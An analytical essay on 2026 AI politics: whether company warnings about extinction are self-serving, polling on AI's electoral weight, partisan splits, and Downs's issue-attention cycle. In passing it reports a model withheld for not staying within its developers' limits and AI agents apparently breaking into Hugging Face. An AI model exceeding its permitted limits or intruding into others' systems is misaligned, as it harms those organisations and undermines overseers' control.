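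Other versions of the charge are that talk of extinction makes a product look powerful to investors, or that expensive safety rules keep small competitors out. The industry's own political committees often make the second claim, accusing "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Sacks thinks the warnings damage the industry and Kayser-Bril thinks they protect it, so they can't both be right about the industry as a whole.

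### How well the charge holds up

Some of this concern predates the companies' products. Altman warned about superhuman AI ten months before OpenAI launched, and Shane Legg had links to the Singularity Institute before he co-founded DeepMind. Neither had a chatbot to defend against European regulation at the time. A White House report from October 2016 also qualifies Kayser-Bril's history of policy documents. It mentioned that superintelligent machines might drive humans extinct, but advised that such worries should have little influence on policy at the time.

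A critic can answer that Altman was about to start a company and that frightening predictions helped to recruit staff and donors. Open Philanthropy, an early donor to OpenAI, was interested in the danger. The early dates of the warnings show that executives didn't invent them in 2023 to escape regulation, but they may have found a new use for a belief they already held.

The broken moratorium is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute, which sells no AI, issued the letter and asked all laboratories to stop at the same time. An executive who stopped alone would have fallen behind competitors without making anyone much safer, so a sincere signatory might also have carried on. Kayser-Bril's case is stronger against Musk, who founded a new AI company that same year. Kayser-Bril adds that Musk had promoted his "hyperloop" transport idea in 2013 to block a Californian railway.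 Even if that is right, it is evidence only about Musk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had no AI company to protect when they gave their warnings.

If executives were using warnings of extinction to avoid binding rules, we would expect them to lobby against such rules too. At OpenAI the two have sometimes gone together. Altman signed the extinction statement, and Brockman funded the network that helped defeat the author of New York's AI law. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, but a national law can also serve to override stricter state laws. Build American AI's adverts also asked for a national standard, but Transformer found that the group had never explained in detail what the standard should contain.

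Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern. Its leaders warn about AI at least as loudly, yet it supports regulation, and Amodei was one of the donors to the network that supported Bores. Critics reply that a rich company can afford audits and paperwork that would ruin a start-up. This would explain Anthropic's support, but it is a different argument from Kayser-Bril's, because a company that wants rules to burden its rivals can't also be using talk of extinction to prevent them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that campaigners aren't raising the alarm to help the laboratories, but he saw a real risk that many of them were "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

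The European example is also mixed. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules on uses such as hiring software and added duties for developers of the most powerful general models, so a year of talk about extinction hadn't stopped binding rules. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review, and Kayser-Bril can fairly say that people harmed by biased software are still waiting for protection. But the delay came nearly three years after the speech he quotes, and businesses had many other reasons to ask for it. The experiments on news headlines also found little sign that reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms.

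Stopping work costs an AI company more money than issuing a warning. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, Axios reported. The following month it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its developers' limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. A model that OpenAI couldn't sell and that didn't do as it was told would be a poor way to advertise the company's power. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

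Kayser-Bril wrote in April, before these pauses, but a critic could still reasonably discount them. The pauses came after break-ins that exposed the companies to investigations and lawsuits, so ordinary commercial caution could explain them. They were also short. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had already weakened its promise to stop when its safeguards were inadequate, and would now stop only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The alarm did not scare investors away from OpenAI either, which was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in late September, according to Reuters. The pauses are evidence that the companies take some dangers seriously enough to lose money over them, but those dangers may be hacking and legal liability rather than extinction.

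The charge is therefore more convincing as a claim about how some executives use the warnings than as an account of where the warnings came from. It may be true of some companies and not others. Merve Hickok, who heads a group that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, has a complaint that applies whether or not the people involved are sincere. She says the money on both sides has polarised the field, and that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it while civil rights get too little attention.

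A bad motive would not make the warnings false. If an executive would talk about extinction whether or not the danger was real, his statements are not evidence either way, and listeners should judge the danger by other evidence rather than conclude that there is none. Cigarette makers had an obvious motive for calling the evidence against them weak, but research on smoking, not their motive, proved them wrong. The investors behind Leading the Future likewise stand to gain if people think the danger is exaggerated, but that doesn't show that the danger is real.

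## Whether worry becomes a political priority, and whether it lasts

Campaigners can make people worry about AI and still get no new laws, because politicians pay most attention to the issues that decide votes. In October 2026, 35% of Americans counted AI among the most important issues for their vote in the 3 November midterm elections, compared with 85% for the economy. Far more than 35% were worried about AI, so many worried people must not have considered it one of the most important issues for their vote.

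### What people want done

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a Chicago research organisation, asked Americans in September 2026 about the pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times reports that 64% thought it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Only about half wanted it to prioritise promoting innovation, and slightly fewer wanted it to prioritise competing with China.

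YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September, a few days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others. But very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents preferred to slow it down, though most also thought America had to develop AI faster than China.

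These wishes conflict, since a country that slows down alone may lose its lead, and neither poll made people choose between them. Quinnipiac University came closer in late September, when 86% of its respondents supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development, EconoTimes reports. But respondents can't see anything they would personally lose from slower development. Support would probably be lower if the question said that safer AI meant letting China take the lead or waiting longer for a cancer drug.

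### How AI ranked before the election

AI's rank depends heavily on how many issues a respondent may pick. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) made voters choose one issue from a list of 16, and an NBC News poll discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) asked for the single most important issue. AP-NORC let people count several issues as important. Gallup had voters rate 11 issues one by one, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*.

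| Poll | What the figure counts | AI or data centres | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Biggest issue facing the country | AI, 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| NBC News, October 2026, in Reason | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres, 3% | Cost of living |
| Gallup, October 2026, in UA.News and EconoTimes | "Extremely important" to their vote | Data-centre construction, 30% | Economy and healthcare, 50% each |
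| AP-NORC, October 2026, in EconoTimes | Among the most important issues for their vote | AI, 35% | Economy, 85% |

Gallup's 30% for data centres was one point above climate change, which came last of the 11 issues. Neither UA.News nor EconoTimes mentions a separate Gallup question about AI in general. AI fares even worse in Gallup's monthly open question about the country's most important problem. The *Most Important Problem* table has no category for AI, and the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1% in autumn 2026, or about ten people in a sample of 1,000.

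Small percentages are normal when people can name only one issue. When Pew Research Center asked an open question, government ethics came second, after the economy, with 9%, according to UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors*. So the 3% in NBC's poll isn't trivial, especially since hardly anyone would have named data centres two years earlier. But even in AP-NORC's poll, which had the best result for AI, people picked the economy more than twice as often as AI.

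The two AP-NORC polls also give a rough minimum for the share of people worried about AI's pace who don't treat AI as a political priority. If everyone who counted AI among the issues most important to their vote also thought it was developing too fast, they would make up 35 of the 64 points. The other 29 points, nearly half of the total, would be people who worried about the pace but did not count AI among those issues. The real share is probably higher, because some people who care about AI want it to go faster.

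In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters, and only 6% included AI or data centres.

### What voters said afterwards

After the election, pollsters disagreed about how much AI had mattered. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI ranked last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also says that they were a major factor for over half of voters. This is probably the same result, because American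 networks have long shared an exit poll.

Both findings can be true, because a voter may consider several issues major factors but have only one main reason. The exit poll also named data centres, which some voters might not have brought up themselves. CBS News (2026) found that the economy was voters' top issue, followed by the state of democracy. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that in a separate Associated Press survey, more than half of voters called government corruption crucial, slightly more than said the same of the cost of living. Less than half as many voters called data centres crucial as called corruption crucial.

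Voters showed their opposition to data centres much more clearly when they could decide on them directly. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Voters don't have to weigh a ballot measure against concerns like grocery prices, so one side can win easily even if the issue changes few people's choice of candidate.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives anger about data centres some of the credit. In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), a team of survey researchers reports on its August poll of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House district and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to voting Democratic after the researchers allowed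 for party and ideology. However, some people may oppose data centres because they dislike Trump, who promotes them, so the link does not show that opposition to data centres changed votes.

However, Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the subject no longer set the candidates apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been the quickest to try a new message.

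Almost all of this evidence is about data centres. In the August survey, 13% of respondents gave a general distrust of AI or its industry as their reason for opposing them, and many more gave environmental reasons. None of these reports describes an exit poll question about losing control of AI. Candidates also can't easily write a bill to address the broader unease that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, described at a Newsweek event. He said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control.

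Politicians may still act as if AI had decided elections. A newly elected senator who reads that the backlash against AI helped her party win has a reason to sponsor an AI bill, even if that claim is exaggerated.

### How party leaders divide an issue

Few people have time to work out their own view of misaligned AI, so many adopt the views of politicians they trust. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that the effect on public opinion depends on whether political leaders agree. If they do, supporters of both parties who follow the news move in the same direction. If leaders disagree, these supporters accept their own party's message and reject the other's, so their opinions diverge. People who ignore politics change their views least, because they hear neither message.

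Trump, the most powerful Republican, called the warnings about AI a "hoax", while Ted Cruz and Steve Bannon took them seriously, as did Bernie Sanders on the left. Republicans were therefore hearing contradictory messages from people they trust.

Democrats were more alarmed than Republicans. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In YouGov's polls, a gap in concern about extinction has opened since 2023, because liberals became more worried while conservatives hardly changed.

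Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have kept conservatives from reacting to news that would otherwise have alarmed them, or liberals may have turned against AI because Trump and some very rich men were promoting it. The numbers fit either explanation, and both may be right. Zaller's theory implies that if leaders' messages caused the split, it should be widest among people who follow politics closely, which a pollster could check cheaply.

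The parties are much closer on what the government should do. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll wanted AI under human control and workers protected. In the CBS survey, views of AI didn't closely follow party or age, and people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

Americans did not clearly favor either party on AI before the election. About four in ten told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on the issue, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest were split between the two. Only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better at handling it. Two thirds of Americans disapproved of Trump's record on AI, but 64% disapproved of his overall performance in a later AP-NORC poll, so the AI rating may reflect views of him more than views of AI.

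The election could change this. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026) describes a poll for Climate Power in which voters in battleground races preferred Democrats on AI data centres by 21 points. Climate Power campaigns against Republican energy policy and wants candidates to conclude that the issue helps Democrats. If Democrats do adopt AI as their cause, they will probably push harder for laws, and Republican voters will have a new reason to dismiss the danger.

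### What governments did

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It let Trump respond to public worry without agreeing to slow AI development. The United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a series of talks a few days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping. In Britain, Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI bill that month, though the government had not announced one for the most advanced models.

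None of these steps required much of any government. Some of the Democrats elected in November want to go further. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, called for an agency that would evaluate the most capable models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* (2026). But Trump can veto any such law, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers of Congress. Any law that passes soon will therefore need Republican votes or his consent, so the division between the parties affects what can pass.

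### Downs's cycle

Campaigners who hope for a law in 2029 need public interest to last until then. The American economist Anthony Downs thought public interest in an issue usually fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay prompted by Americans' sudden interest in pollution, he described a five-stage issue-attention cycle.

1. The pre-problem stage. Experts or campaigners are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed. AI spent about seventy years here, from Turing's radio talk to the release of ChatGPT.

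2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events bring the problem to everyone's attention, and people are confident that society can solve it quickly if it tries. The summer and autumn of 2026 supplied the alarm. The enthusiasm is harder to find, given how few people trusted either party to deal with AI.

3. Realising the cost. People discover that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. The CBS respondents who wanted slower AI, new medical treatments and a lead over China may have been getting close to this.

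4. Gradual decline. Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened by the sacrifices, and others get bored. By then another issue has usually reached its second stage and takes the attention.

5. The post-problem stage. The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. But the agencies and laws that date from the second stage often survive, and public attention tends to stay higher than it was before the cycle began.

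AI seems to be somewhere between the second and third stages. The fit is loose, partly because Downs was describing problems that held intense public attention for a while, and AI never came near the top of voters' lists of priorities. His account is also easy to apply after the fact. He gave no length for any stage, so a drop in concern could be the start of the fourth stage or a quiet month in the news.

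He said that problems that go through the cycle meet three conditions: most people don't suffer from them as much as some minority does, the arrangements that cause them bring large benefits to a majority or a powerful minority, and they aren't exciting enough to hold an audience for long. AI easily meets the second condition. The risk of extinction meets the first, because nobody has suffered from it yet. The third is doubtful, since machines that break into companies can make exciting news.

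### What happened to climate change

The rise and fall of concern about climate change partly fits Downs's account. Gallup has asked Americans for decades how much they worry about global warming. The share who worried "a great deal" fell from 41% in 2007, the year after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, to 25% in 2011. The evidence for warming hadn't weakened, but the country had gone through a severe recession, and people who fear for their jobs have less attention to spare for the future.

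Party signals also changed. In 2008 the Republican Newt Gingrich and the Democrat Nancy Pelosi appeared together in a television advert calling for action on climate change. Three years later, while running for president, Gingrich called it one of the dumbest things he had done in recent years. Cruz could end up in a similar position if fear of AI comes to seem like a Democratic opinion.

The worry then returned, which a simple reading of Downs would not predict. By 2017, 45% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming, more than before the fall. Yet in October 2026 climate change was still last on Gallup's list of midterm issues, with 29% of voters calling it extremely important. In the Echelon poll, 1% of voters chose the combined option of climate change and the environment as the country's biggest issue. An issue can worry a large part of the country for decades without deciding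 many elections. Climate change had by then been well known for more than thirty years, and far more organisations, scientists and donors supported work on it than support work on AI safety.

Congress has legislated on climate change despite its low salience. In 2022 Democrats passed by far the largest American climate law without a single Republican vote. They could because their leaders, donors and activists cared about climate change much more than the average voter did. Three years later Republicans ended or cut short many of the law's tax credits, and few voters punished them for it. AI laws that only one party supports would be vulnerable to the same kind of reversal.

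### Why AI might hold attention longer

AI companies release new models every few months, and both releases and accidents give reporters a reason to return to the subject. Climate change also brings disasters, but people can blame an individual flood on the weather, whereas OpenAI's own investigation found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. People could still get bored of frequent accidents if none of them does much harm, and Downs expected boredom to contribute to the decline in public attention.

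Many people also use AI daily. Downs thought interest fades because most people rarely feel the problem themselves, but that is less true of a technology that may be changing their work. Mamo heard younger union members in Michigan worry about what AI would do to the careers they were just starting, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, heard the same from students there who are skilled programmers. These people are unlikely to forget about AI, though they may see it as a threat to their income for years without thinking about extinction.

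Daily use can also make people less willing to accept limits. In the Annenberg surveys, frequent users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country. Someone who relies on a chatbot for half of her work would lose something if the government restricted it, and this sort of loss ends public enthusiasm in Downs's third stage. Campaigners can reply that slowing the most advanced research would not affect existing products, so it would mainly hurt a handful of companies and their investors. But those investors are a powerful minority in Downs's sense, and they have already shown that they will spend heavily on elections.

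### After the election

Polls from November and December show no collapse in concern, but they give little basis for saying it has lasted. In CBS News's exit poll, most voters thought AI was doing more harm than good. In September, a narrow majority had told Quinnipiac much the same about AI's effect on their daily lives. The two questions differ, and midterm voters are older than the public as a whole, so the similar results are only weak evidence that concern has held up. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

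Election day was also only eight weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction barely fell in the months after the 2023 pause letter and was clearly lower only a year later. If concern fades at a similar speed after the warnings of September 2026, polls will not show a clear drop until well into 2027. No pollster appears to have repeated a question about extinction since the election.

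WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reported on 4 December that more than seven in ten voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey were concerned about misleading AI-generated political content. Republicans were slightly more concerned than Democrats. More than half thought they had seen political content made partly with AI during the campaign.
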